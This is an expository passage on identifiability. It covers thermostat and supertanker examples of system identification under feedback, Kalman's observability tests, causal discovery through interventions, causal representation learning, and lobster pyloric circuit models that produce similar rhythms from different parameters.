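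Changing the thermostat's gain also works. With K = 0.5, a − bK is 0.65 in the insulated room and 0.55 in the draughty one. For the insulated room, records at both gains give two equations, a − b = 0.4 and a − 0.5b = 0.65, so a = 0.9 and b = 0.5. The algebra is the same as for the two-number box, with −K as the dial. Gustavsson and colleagues proved that switching between two suitably different controllers is enough to identify any linear system with as many inputs as outputs.

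Some controllers reveal the mechanism without such help. If the thermostat responds one step late, so that u(k) = −T(k−1), the room follows T(k+1) = a·T(k) − b·T(k−1) + e(k), and the record determines a and b separately. *Identification and the Information Matrix* (Gevers et al., 2009) explains that whether noise alone provides enough variation depends on how complex the controller is.

But the late thermostat helps only if the observer already knows the form of the room's equation. If the walls store heat and return it a step later, the equation gains the term 0.1·T(k−1). With a = 0.9 and b = 0.6, this room produces the same records as the insulated room, because 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. Gustavsson and colleagues stress that an analyst cannot tell afterwards from such data whether the data were good enough to identify the system.

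Most household thermostats only switch the heater on or off. A room gets the same heating whether it is 1 degree or 2 degrees too cold, so comparing how its temperature changes next in the two cases reveals *a*. This also assumes that the room's own response is linear.

### Persistent excitation

Turning the thermostat off is not enough if the heater then runs at a constant level. With one unit of heating and no noise, the insulated room settles at b/(1 − a) = 5 degrees above its usual temperature, and so does a room with a = 0.8 and b = 1. Once both temperatures have settled, the two rooms produce the same record.

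Control engineers call an input persistently exciting if it varies enough to reveal the mechanism. To check an input u(0), u(1), …, u(N−1), they write a matrix with k rows. The first row is u(0), u(1), …, u(N−k), and each row after that starts one step later. The input is persistently exciting of order k if the matrix has full row rank, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others. Then no fixed linear rule holds for every run of k consecutive inputs.

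The constant input 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 has order 1, because each value equals the one before it. The pulse 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 has order 3, because the rows of its three-row matrix, (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), are linearly independent. No five-value input can have a higher order.

A theorem named after the control theorist Jan Willems establishes how much input variation is enough for a noise-free linear system that is controllable, meaning that suitable inputs can bring its state to any value. *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (2023) explains that if such a system has n state variables, an input of order n + L is enough for the record to determine every possible run of L inputs and outputs. For large enough L, the record also determines the mechanism up to a change of coordinates, a symmetry that Kalman's theorem below makes precise.

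An input of lower order may work from one starting state and fail from another. Under constant heating of one unit, the insulated room goes from 0 to 0.5 and then 0.95, which gives b = 0.5 and a = 0.9. If it starts at 5, it stays there and reveals only the ratio b/(1 − a). *A note on input signal generators* (2026) reports that, for systems with one input, an input of order below L always fails, and one of order at least L but below n + L typically fails from some starting states. *A new perspective on Willems' fundamental lemma* (2025) proves a related result about the states: an input guarantees n linearly independent states for every controllable system with n state variables, from every starting state, if and only if its order is at least n.

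In a noisy room under the original thermostat, the heater's power varies irregularly and can pass the rank test for any order that the length of the record allows. The observer still cannot separate a from b, because all of that variation comes from the temperature. Gustavsson and colleagues' theorem on feedback therefore requires the added signal, d, to be persistently exciting.

### Experiments on a working plant

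Engineers usually have to experiment with the controller on. Automatic Control Linköping's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) says switching it off would be expensive in systems such as factories, heating systems and water supplies. Some systems also need a controller to stay within bounds. Gustavsson and colleagues describe a ball on a bar tilted by a motor. Without control, the ball soon rolls off the end. They left the controller on, disturbed the ball's target position for 20 seconds and recovered the physical relation between the bar's angle and the ball's motion, except for very slow movements.

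They also compared two experiments on a 255,000-ton supertanker in the Indian Ocean. One lasted 78 minutes with the autopilot off, and the other lasted 59 minutes with a simple autopilot on and an added rudder signal. The experiments gave similar models of how the ship responds to its rudder, with similar accuracy. With the autopilot on, the variance of the rudder movements was about four times as large, but the variance of the ship's heading was only a quarter as large.

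Feedback can improve an experiment when the output's variance is limited. In the insulated room with the thermostat off, the temperature variance is already 5.3 times the noise variance. If the occupants will tolerate 6 times, a probing signal can add only 0.7 times. With K = 1.8, a − bK is zero, and the noise alone produces a temperature variance equal to its own. The experimenter can then use a probing signal with about 36 times the variance she could use with the thermostat off. Gustavsson and colleagues recommend using feedback to reduce the output variance as far as possible, then adding a signal until the variance reaches the limit. But the best gain, 1.8, is a/b, which depends on the numbers she is trying to find, so she has to start with a rough guess.

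Probing can be risky. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) simulated a robot that a controller steered towards a target while an added signal disturbed it. Raising the signal's standard deviation from 10 to 50 pushed the robot further off its intended path.

Some methods of analysis can fail even with good probing. If someone leaves a window open, the room stays cold for many steps and the thermostat turns up the heater, so the heating depends on past noise. Enqvist explains in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems* that an analyst can recover a system's response with a crude noise model when the controller is off, but the same analysis usually gives a wrong answer when the controller is on, however long the record. In his example with 10,000 readings, a method without a proper noise model failed, while one that described the noise accurately succeeded.

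Enqvist also succeeded by estimating the part of the input that came from the known reference signal and then using only that part to model the system. Another option is to model the whole loop from reference signal to output and then calculate the system's part of it. This requires exact knowledge of the controller, including any limits on its output. Error bars can mislead here. In one analysis in the Linköping exercises, noise and feedback together produce a peak that the real system does not have, and the calculated uncertainty around it is low.

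*Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) is about heat exchangers, which pass heat from one fluid to another. In its simplified example, two parameters are identifiable when the controller is off, but not when it is on and its gain is unknown. They become identifiable again if the engineer knows the gain and varies one of the external inputs. We can see why from the room, where someone who changes the thermostat's setting and records only the setting and the temperature learns the product bK, but needs K to find b.

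### Finding the state

So far the thermometer has shown the room's whole state. Now take two adjoining rooms whose temperatures above the outdoor temperature are x₁ and x₂. In each step, a room keeps 80 per cent of its own value and gains 10 per cent of its neighbour's:

x₁(k+1) = 0.8·x₁(k) + 0.1·x₂(k)

x₂(k+1) = 0.1·x₁(k) + 0.8·x₂(k).

The engineer knows these equations and wants to find both temperatures from one sensor. Engineers write linear systems like this one as x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k), with output y(k) = C·x(k). A holds the four coefficients above, B describes the effect of the heating, and C describes the sensor. With no heating, the readings from a starting state x are Cx, CAx, CA²x and so on.

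*Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) gives a test for whether such readings determine the state. For n state variables, we stack the rows C, CA, …, CA^(n−1) into a matrix. The system is observable exactly when this matrix has rank n. Later readings add nothing because Aⁿ is a linear combination of lower powers of A.

If the sensor shows the sum of the two temperatures, C is (1, 1) and CA is (0.9, 0.9). The rows are multiples of each other, so the rank is 1 and the test fails. Starting temperatures of (3, 1) and (2, 2) both give readings of 4, 3.6, 3.24 and so on.

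If the sensor is in the first room, C is (1, 0) and CA is (0.8, 0.1). These rows have rank 2, so the system passes. Readings of 3 and 2.5 give x₁ = 3 and 0.8·3 + 0.1·x₂ = 2.5, so x₂ = 1. The estimate can still be inaccurate, because an error of 0.1 degrees in the second reading would change the estimate of x₂ by a whole degree.

Turning on a heater cannot rescue the failing sensor. The reading after k steps is

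y(k) = CAᵏx(0) + CAᵏ⁻¹B·u(0) + … + CB·u(k−1).

Only the first term depends on the starting state, so the engineer can subtract the rest. If a heater adds half a degree to each room, the next reading is 4.6 instead of 3.6 for both (3, 1) and (2, 2).

In a nonlinear system, the effect of an input can depend on the state, so she may be unable to subtract it. Suppose she can open a window that removes half of the first room's warmth during a step. From (3, 1) the next sum is 3.6 − 1.5 = 2.1, but from (2, 2) it is 3.6 − 1 = 2.6. Opening the window therefore lets her distinguish in one step two states that gave the same sensor readings with it closed. For the same reason, the electric fish gains information by moving.

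### What a linear system's responses determine

Kalman also asked what an engineer can learn when she does not know A, B and C. The two rooms are easier to analyze using the sum of their temperatures, s = x₁ + x₂, and the difference, d = x₁ − x₂. Without heating, s shrinks to 0.9 of its value at each step and d to 0.7, and neither affects the other. The positions of the heater and the sensor determine whether experiments reveal d.

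| | Equal heat to both rooms | Heat to the first room only |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor shows the sum | The heater cannot change d and the sensor does not show it | The heater changes d but the sensor does not show it |
| Sensor in the first room | The sensor would show d but the heater cannot change it | The heater changes d and the sensor shows it |

Suppose both rooms start at the outdoor temperature and the engineer records how the sensor responds to heating. She can learn about d only in the arrangement at the bottom right. In the other three, the rooms behave exactly like a system with the single state variable s. Kalman proved that such responses determine only the part of a linear system that is both controllable and observable. If the rooms started at different temperatures, a sensor in the first room would also show the difference dying away, even if the heater could not change it.

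Even that part is identifiable only up to a change of coordinates. If S is an invertible matrix, we can describe the same system by z = Sx instead of x. This replaces A with SAS⁻¹, B with SB and C with CS⁻¹. The response k + 1 steps after a unit pulse is still CAᵏB, because each S cancels with an S⁻¹. We can describe our rooms by two temperatures that affect each other, or by their sum and difference, which do not affect each other. The engineer cannot tell from any experiment with the heater and the sensor which description matches the walls of the building, and the same limit applies to linear models fitted to brain activity. The factors 0.9 and 0.7 are the same in every description, so the engineer can recover them if both s and d are controllable and observable.

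Kalman compared his theorem with Moore's result on the smallest machine. Controllability corresponds to Moore's strong connection, and changing coordinates to renaming the states. Both results leave out whatever never affects the output.

The missing part can be dangerous. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, blamed inaccurate stability analyses on engineers' failure to account for it. One of Kalman's examples has three state variables, but its response to the input looks like that of a stable system with two. A component that the output does not show can grow more than sevenfold per unit of time. When engineers simulated such systems on analog computers, slight electrical noise was enough to start the growth. The output would look normal until the hidden component exceeded the computer's working range.

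## Causal arrows and hidden variables

An engineer who heats a room knows that the heater is the input and the temperature is the output. But when researchers find that two quantities vary together, such as the activity of two genes, they often do not know which one affects the other, or whether something unmeasured affects both.

Suppose X and Y both follow a normal, or Gaussian, distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8. At least three mechanisms fit, each with independent Gaussian noise:

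- X causes Y, with Y = 0.8·X + noise of variance 0.36.
- Y causes X, with X = 0.8·Y + noise of variance 0.36.
- A hidden variable Z of variance 1 causes both, with X = √0.8·Z + noise and Y = √0.8·Z + noise, where each noise term has variance 0.2.

The means, variances and covariance determine a Gaussian distribution of two variables, so any set of records is equally probable under all three mechanisms. Picking out the records in which X happens to be near 2 doesn't help distinguish the mechanisms, because Y averages about 1.6 in those records under all three.

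Setting X to 2 is different, because it cuts X off from whatever normally determines it.

| Mechanism | Mean of Y after setting X = 2 | Mean of X after setting Y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 1.6 | 0 |
| Y causes X | 0 | 1.6 |
| Hidden common cause | 0 | 0 |

The first experiment separates "X causes Y" from the other two mechanisms, and the second separates those two from each other.

Even more explanations fit the records if X may affect Y while a hidden variable also affects both. Then Y = b·X + W, where W includes the hidden influence and has covariance 0.8 − b with X. Every value of b fits the records. If b is −1, setting X to 2 gives Y a mean of −2, even though X and Y tend to rise and fall together when nobody intervenes.

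### Three variables

Researchers often draw causes as a directed acyclic graph. An arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and no path of arrows leads back to its start. This rules out feedback loops like the one a thermostat creates.

With three variables, records alone sometimes reveal the direction of an arrow, but not in the chain X → Y → Z. There, X and Z are correlated, but they are independent among records with the same value of Y, because X affects Z only through Y. The reversed chain X ← Y ← Z and the fork X ← Y → Z produce the same pattern. Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent, and no amount of passive observation can distinguish them without further assumptions.

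The collider X → Y ← Z produces a different pattern. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, and a bell rings unless both coins land tails. The coins are independent. But if the bell has rung and one coin shows tails, the other must show heads, so the coins are dependent once we know that the bell rang. An observer can therefore tell a collider from a chain without an experiment.

This reasoning assumes faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data follows from the graph rather than from coincidence. The assumption fails if the bell rings only when the coins match, because each coin alone is then independent of the bell, although both affect it. An observer who compared the coins and the bell only in pairs would find no connection.

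Passive observation uniquely identifies only four of the 25 directed acyclic graphs on three variables: the graph with no arrows and the three colliders. The six graphs with one arrow form three pairs of equivalent graphs. The nine chains and forks form three groups of three equivalent graphs, and the six graphs that connect every pair of variables are all equivalent.

Experiments can orient the remaining arrows. If the graph is a chain or a fork with Y in the middle, an experimenter can set Y at random and see what responds. Only Z responds in X → Y → Z, only X responds in X ← Y ← Z, and both respond in the fork X ← Y → Z. Setting X at random is less useful, because it only shows whether the graph is X → Y → Z. If it is, Y and Z respond. If neither responds, the other two graphs remain possible.

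### How many experiments

*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) gives the number of experiments an investigator needs to identify the causal relations among N variables. If each experiment can randomize only one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough when N is more than 2, and some graphs require that many. If each experiment can randomize any number of variables independently of each other, the investigator needs at most log₂(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down.

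They consider what each experiment reveals about each pair of variables. Randomizing one member of a pair shows whether that one directly affects the other. If that one has no direct effect, the arrow may run the other way or there may be no arrow. Randomizing neither shows whether an arrow connects them but may not show its direction. Randomizing both reveals nothing about the pair, because it cuts any arrow between them. Each pair therefore needs two informative tests, and at least one must randomize exactly one member.

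An investigator wants to find the causal arrows among eight variables, numbered 0 to 7. Her first experiment randomizes 4, 5, 6 and 7, the second randomizes 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the third randomizes 1, 3, 5 and 7. For any two variables, at least one of these experiments randomizes one and leaves the other alone. For some pairs, another experiment does the reverse. But all three experiments randomize variable 7, so they can't distinguish an arrow into 7 from no arrow. A fourth round, in which she observes without randomizing anything, settles this. Randomizing one variable at a time could take seven rounds instead of four.

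With 64 variables, an experimenter might need 63 experiments if she can randomize only one variable at a time, and at most seven if she can randomize any number at once. Eberhardt and colleagues show that 19 are enough if each experiment can randomize up to eight variables.

These counts assume no hidden common causes, no feedback and no bias from how the investigator selects her sample. They also assume faithfulness and enough data to establish every independence with certainty. Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that when there are hidden common causes, N experiments on single variables are always enough to find the causal relations among N visible variables. This agrees with the example of X and Y, where separating all three mechanisms took two experiments.

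*Causal Discovery in Action* (2026) simulated chain reactions among objects and blocked individual objects to see which later events failed to happen. One or two interventions per object were enough to recover the exact causal graph in at least 95 per cent of runs. Rules that inferred causes from timing or collisions made large errors, partly because separate parts of a reaction can happen in parallel.

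### Why a perfect fit is not enough

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, divides causal questions into three levels, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers what we observe when we leave the system alone, and doing covers what would happen if we intervened. Imagining covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) formalize this division in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. By their causal hierarchy theorem, complete knowledge of one level leaves questions at the level above unanswered for almost every causal model. The three mechanisms for X and Y are an example of the gap between seeing and doing.

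A drug trial can show how often patients recover with and without a drug, but not always what would have happened to the same patients under the other treatment. Suppose half the patients given the drug recover, and so do half of those not given it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and harm everyone who would otherwise have recovered. No trial of any size can distinguish these possibilities if each patient can receive only one of the two treatments and nothing else about the patients predicts who recovers.

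Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Causal-Neural Connection*, asked whether a neural network trained on observations could learn the right mechanism despite the theorem, since a large enough network can approximate almost any function. They defined neural causal models, in which a network computes each variable from its causes and random noise. For variables with finitely many values, they proved that some neural causal model matches any given system at all three levels.

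However, other neural causal models fit observations of the same system perfectly and give different answers about interventions. Xia and colleagues prove that a perfect fit to observations guarantees correct predictions about interventions only for a set of systems with measure zero. Roughly speaking, a system drawn at random would have no chance of being in that set. Using a larger network or more observations does not change this.

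Observations can determine the effect of an intervention when combined with additional causal knowledge. If a researcher knows that X causes Y and that they have no common cause, she can calculate from the records, without an experiment, that setting X to 2 gives Y a mean of 1.6. Xia and colleagues give an algorithm that decides whether observations determine a particular effect, given a causal graph that has to come from another source.

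### Arrows without experiments

Wang, Richardson and Robins note in *Causal Inference* (2025) that causal conclusions require assumptions beyond those needed to study associations. An assumption about the form of the mechanism can sometimes determine a causal arrow without an experiment.

Suppose that X and a noise term E are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that Y = 0.8·X + 0.6·E. X and Y still have variance 1 and covariance 0.8, but they are no longer Gaussian. Y is equally likely to be 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 or −1.4.

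An analyst who sees only X and Y might try the reverse mechanism, X = 0.8·Y + noise. The noise would have to be −0.12 when Y is 1.4, 0.84 when Y is 0.2, −0.84 when Y is −0.2, and 0.12 when Y is −1.4. Its size would therefore depend on Y, being large when Y is near zero and small when Y is far from it. If the analyst assumes that the effect is linear, that the noise is independent of the cause and that there is no hidden common cause, she has to conclude that X causes Y. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, describe non-Gaussianity as the property that makes the direction identifiable in linear models. With Gaussian noise, both directions would pass the test of independence between the noise and the supposed cause.

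But a nonlinear mechanism with the opposite arrow fits the same records. Y takes one of its four values at random, and X is +1 if Y is positive and −1 if it is negative, with no noise added to X. If the experimenter sets Y to 2, X is always +1 under this mechanism, whereas under the original one it is equally likely to be +1 or −1.

The records therefore rule out the reverse linear mechanism, but only the assumption of linearity rules out the nonlinear one. The data can sometimes show that at least one assumption is false, as they would if the noise depended on the supposed cause whichever causal direction was assumed. But they cannot confirm the assumptions, because the linear model in this example passes its test whether X causes Y or the nonlinear mechanism produced the data.

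Better evidence for such assumptions comes from cases where the causal direction is already known. *CDFM* (2026) trained a model entirely on artificial causal mechanisms, then tested it on 95 such cases from the Tübingen benchmark, each a pair of real variables. The model had to infer the direction from the two variables alone. *CDFM* reports that its approach remains effective across the benchmark's varied domains. The assumptions here lie in the choice of artificial mechanisms, and success on the benchmark is a reason to trust them for similar pairs.

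Experiments need assumptions too, but randomization removes an important one. An experimenter who sets X by tossing a coin knows that no hidden variable influences both X and Y, because the coin alone determined X. She still has to assume that her intervention affects Y only by changing X.

### Hidden variables behind a mixing function

So far, the researcher could measure X and Y directly, but often she can measure only mixtures of the variables she cares about. For instance, two microphones in a room may each pick up two people talking at once. The mixing function, which turns the hidden variables (the sources) into the measurements, is usually unknown. Independent component analysis tries to recover the sources by assuming they are independent of each other.

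This fails for Gaussian sources, even when the mixing is linear. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent Gaussian sources with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint probability density is

p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π)·exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance of the point (s₁, s₂) from the origin. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives t₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and t₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2, which are also independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. If the microphones record s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂, these signals are equal to √2·t₁ and √2·t₂. The recordings fit two speakers who each reach both microphones, and they fit two speakers who each reach only one.

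Non-Gaussian sources do not have this symmetry. If s₁ and s₂ are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, then whenever one of t₁ and t₂ is nonzero, the other is 0. They are therefore dependent, and the analyst can reject them. Only the original sources are independent, apart from changes in order, sign and scale.

If the mixing can be nonlinear, non-Gaussianity is no longer enough to identify the sources, as Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999. According to *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018), for any two measured variables they could construct a function of both that is independent of the first.

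A percentile is one such function. If we measure people's heights and weights, we can replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. At every height the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so they are independent of height. Height and percentile together determine weight, so they qualify as independent sources of both measurements. We could also start with weight and use each person's height percentile among people of the same weight. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* calls this "the absurd case", because any measured variable could count as a source. Requiring the sources to be non-Gaussian doesn't help, because a nonlinear change of scale can give each one any continuous distribution.

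The same construction lets us write weight as a function of height and independent noise, or height as a function of weight and independent noise. If every nonlinear mechanism is allowed, we can no longer use the independence of the noise to infer the direction of the causal arrow.

### Intervening on hidden variables

Researchers in causal representation learning try to recover hidden variables that may affect one another. Since 2022, they have proved that interventions on those variables can make this possible.

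Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, give an example of what goes wrong when one variable has no intervention. In the first model, Z₂ affects Z₁, and e₁ and e₂ are independent noise terms with variance 1:

Z₂ = e₂, Z₁ = −Z₂ + e₁

X₁ = −2·Z₁ + 2·Z₂, X₂ = 2·Z₁ − Z₂.

In the second model, the hidden variables are independent and the mixing is different:

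Z₂ = e₂, Z₁ = e₁

X₁ = −2·Z₁ + 4·Z₂, X₂ = 2·Z₁ − 3·Z₂.

Substituting the noise terms gives X₁ = −2e₁ + 4e₂ and X₂ = 2e₁ − 3e₂ in both models, so they produce the same observations. They still do after an intervention that reduces the variance of Z₂ to a quarter, because the intervention changes e₂ in the same way in both.

An intervention on Z₁ distinguishes the two models. Suppose it replaces Z₁ with fresh noise of variance 1. In the first model, this breaks the link from Z₂ to Z₁, and the variance of X₁ falls from 20 to 8. In the second model, Z₂ does not influence Z₁, and the variance of X₁ stays at 20. Squires and colleagues call an intervention perfect if it removes all influence from a variable's usual causes. They prove that for linear models with linear mixing, one perfect intervention on each hidden variable is enough when combined with ordinary observations, and that some models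 need an intervention on every hidden variable.

The investigator does not have to know which variable each intervention changes. In an example Squires and colleagues suggest, the hidden variables are a cell's internal conditions, such as protein concentrations, and the interventions are exposures to different small molecules. Each molecule would have to disrupt exactly one mechanism, which the researchers do not expect of every molecule.

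Two papers from 2023 allow nonlinear mixing. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* assumes that the causal relations among the hidden variables are linear. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, by von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, allows those relations to be nonlinear too.

| Theorem | Hidden causal relations | Mixing | Interventions that are enough |
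|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One perfect intervention per variable |
| *Learning Linear Causal Representations* | Linear with Gaussian noise | Nonlinear | One per variable |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, two variables | Nonlinear | Nonlinear | One perfect intervention per variable |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, any number | Nonlinear | Nonlinear | Two different perfect interventions per variable |

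The first three also use data without interventions. For two variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues also assume that the normal and altered mechanisms are not finely tuned to each other. For the last theorem, the investigator must know which datasets come from interventions on the same variable, but need not know which variable it is.

The last theorem works by comparing two such datasets. Suppose that one intervention gives the hidden variable V a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that another gives it mean 1 and the same variance. For any image or other measurement x, we can ask how probable it is in each dataset. The mixing function and all the other mechanisms are the same in both, so they cancel in the ratio:

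log [p₀(x) / p₁(x)] = ½ − V.

The left side depends only on measurements, so with enough data we can calculate V for every image. With other pairs of distributions, the ratio may give a stretched version of V, so the theorem recovers each variable only up to a change of scale.

Further interventions can't remove that ambiguity. One analyst might recover a hidden temperature in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit. Any experiment that sets the temperature to 20 in the first description sets it to 68 in the second, and the measurements are the same. The variables can also be put in any order that respects the arrows. But von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that a standard measure of how strongly one variable affects another is the same in all the remaining descriptions.

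These theorems also require the mixing function to be invertible. If it is not, interventions may have to be combined with other assumptions. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) studies linear systems with more hidden variables than measured ones. In these systems, one perfect intervention per hidden variable is enough to recover the model if the noise is non-Gaussian and the analyst uses higher-order statistics of the data. Variances and covariances alone are not enough.

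### A tunnel of light

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three such methods on a real apparatus, a tunnel with a coloured light at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarizing filters in between. A computer sets the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the filters. These five settings are the hidden variables, which the methods have to recover from the camera's images and, for one method, readings from light and angle sensors.

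The images contain enough information to identify all five settings. Gamella and colleagues trained an ordinary model on images labelled with the true settings, and it reliably recovered all five from new images.

The first method came from *Learning Linear Causal Representations*. It received 60,000 unlabelled images, including 10,000 for an intervention on each setting. Gamella and colleagues scored it by the average correlation between the true settings and the recovered variables, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.285 on real images and 0.891 on images from a simulator of the tunnel. On the real images, it also produced very different causal graphs each time they trained it from a new random start.

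Gamella and colleagues attribute the failure to noise in the real images. The method assumes that the same settings always give the same image, as they do in the simulator. In the real tunnel, the light flickers 2,000 times a second and the camera adds an amount of noise that depends on the filters. The theorem may still be correct, but the tunnel does not satisfy its assumptions.

The other two methods did about as badly on simulated images as on real ones, so noise alone cannot explain their results. One compared different sets of measurements to find the settings they shared. It recovered the colours but could not recover the filter angles from the images, even when it also had sensors that measured those angles almost perfectly. The other used sequences of images with labels showing which setting had changed, and recovered none of the settings well. Gamella and colleagues could not rule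 out that a different network design or more data would have helped.

The published abstract says that the methods "all fail to recover" the hidden variables. Gamella and colleagues later changed this to say that the methods do not consistently recover them. The computer generated the causal relations among the settings, so the test could check the methods' assumptions about mixing but not their assumptions about hidden causes in nature.

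A method can capture the hidden variables jointly without separating them. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) tested several methods on *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark of realistic simulated images and videos. In one setting, the variables learned by one method accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in the true ones, but the average correlation between matched pairs of learned and true variables was 0.36. In another setting, the figures were 94 per cent and 0.62. Rotated Gaussian sources would give a similar result, because together they contain all the information in the original sources, but each one is a mixture of them.

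Researchers have also used the light tunnel for tasks in which more of the variables are visible. *CIDER-FM* (2026) used it to predict how the red light affects a sensor when the filter angles are hidden. *CausalArena* (2026) tested how well various methods find the arrows among measured variables. GIES, an established method, used data from both observations and interventions. It found 72 per cent of the true arrows, but only 42 per cent of the arrows it proposed were real.

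## Brain circuits that produce the same activity

Gamella and colleagues could check their results because a computer had set the hidden variables in the light tunnel. Neuroscientists rarely know the true values inside an animal, but in a simulated circuit they can choose every value and see which choices produce the same activity.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, modelled the pyloric network, a small group of neurons that controls stomach movements in lobsters and crabs. Three kinds of neuron, called PD, LP and PY, fire bursts of electrical pulses in that order, and in lobsters the cycle repeats about every 1.5 seconds. The model has three cells: one for the two PD neurons and the pacemaker neuron connected to them, one for the single LP neuron, and one for the five to eight PY neurons.

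Every synapse (connection between neurons) in the model is inhibitory, so a neuron that fires suppresses the neurons it connects to. The rhythm depends on neurons rebounding from this suppression. The pacemaker cell fires in bursts even on its own, and each burst silences LP and PY. When the burst ends, LP recovers and fires first, then PY.

### Twenty million versions

Prinz and colleagues took five versions of the pacemaker cell, five of LP and six of PY from a database of almost 1.7 million model neurons. The versions differ in their ion channels, the pores that let current cross a cell's membrane. The circuit has seven synapses. Four of them could have a strength of 0, 3, 10, 30 or 100 nanosiemens (nS), a measure of how easily current flows. The three synapses onto PY could also have a strength of 1 nS. The number of circuits is therefore

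(5 × 5 × 6) × 5⁴ × 6³ = 150 × 135,000 = 20,250,000.

The synaptic strengths cover the whole range that could matter, from 0 nS, which has no effect, to 100 nS, which almost fixes the receiving cell's voltage while the synapse is active.

In 4,047,375 of the circuits, or 20 per cent, the cells fired in the right order with a pause after the pacemaker's burst. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test. They measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of the cycle and of each burst, and required each to lie within two standard deviations of its average in recordings from 99 lobsters. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of the total.

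These circuits included all 150 combinations of cells. The five pacemakers differ up to fourfold in the strength of their sodium channels and up to fivefold in one type of potassium channel. Six of the seven synapses took every strength from 0 to 100 nS. The exception, the synapse from LP to PY, exceeded 3 nS in only 0.1 per cent of these circuits, and it is also weak in real animals.

Prinz and colleagues also applied an even stricter test. They picked one fast, one medium and one slow circuit and looked for others within 10 per cent of each on all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207 respectively, and the strengths of most synapses still covered the full range. The three groups used different pacemakers, so the speed of the rhythm reveals something about the pacemaker, but it gives little information about any one of the other cells or most of the synapses.

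These circuits produce similar but not identical outputs, so they are not indistinguishable in the sense of Moore or Kalman. An observer with a perfect model and perfect recordings could use the small differences to tell many of them apart. In practice, she could not rely on such small differences, because lobsters' rhythms vary and the model only roughly matches the real circuit.

A single cell shows how different channels can give the same activity. Suppose it has sodium channels of strength g₁, which pull its voltage towards +50 millivolts, and potassium channels of strength g₂, which pull it towards −90. If both strengths are constant, the cell settles at

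V = (50·g₁ − 90·g₂) / (g₁ + g₂).

With conductances g₁ = 1 nS and g₂ = 6 nS, the resting voltage V is −70 millivolts. A cell with 3 nS and 18 nS has the same resting voltage, because V depends only on the ratio of g₁ to g₂. Injecting a current I shifts the voltage by I/(g₁ + g₂), which depends on their sum. A current of 70 picoamperes raises the first cell's voltage by 10 millivolts and the second's by only 3.3, so an experimenter can tell the two cells apart.

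The simulations show which circuits would work, but they cannot establish on their own whether real animals differ as much as the simulated circuits do. Prinz and colleagues cite measurements in which the strength of a channel in the same identified neuron differs severalfold between animals. Bucher, Prinz and Marder (2005), in *Animal-to-Animal Variability in Motor Pattern Production in Adults and during Growth*, compared 99 adult lobsters with 12 juveniles. The timing of the bursts within the cycle was very similar at the two ages, even though the neurons grow considerably in between. Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, in *Models wagging the dog*, used their own experiments and models to re-examine the claim that animals build their circuits from widely varying parameters.

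### Circuits that differ when disturbed

Some of the model neurons behave alike until something inhibits them. Two of the LP versions fire steadily when left alone. After strong inhibition, one produces a burst that ends by itself, while the other keeps firing until it is inhibited again. One PY version is silent at first but fires indefinitely after a single period of inhibition.

The same can happen to whole circuits. Real pyloric networks produce many different rhythms when chemicals called neuromodulators change their neurons and synapses. Prinz and colleagues point out that fewer of their model circuits might pass if each had to work under all of these conditions. Each neuromodulator would be another test, because two circuits with the same resting rhythm could respond to it differently.

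*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* describes tests of this kind on a modified version of the model. The researchers built 100 circuits with different parameters but similar rhythms, then changed each circuit's parameters to see how well its rhythm persisted. They used 100 because a single circuit might have been atypical. The rhythm withstood changes to synapses better than changes to the cells' own channels.

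### Two explanations of one recording

Nobody can list the possible versions of a mammal's cortex the way Prinz and colleagues did for a circuit of three cells. Neuroscientists instead record many neurons at once and fit a state-space model, in which a few hidden variables, called latents, change over time and drive the recorded activity. If the model is linear, Kalman's change of coordinates applies here too, so the recordings alone cannot determine the latents.

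In *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Interventional State Space Models*, Nejatbakhsh and Wang (2025) describe two models of the motor cortex, which controls movement. An analyst cannot tell the models apart using recordings alone. The state rotates in one model, while in the other an attractor pulls it towards a moving path.

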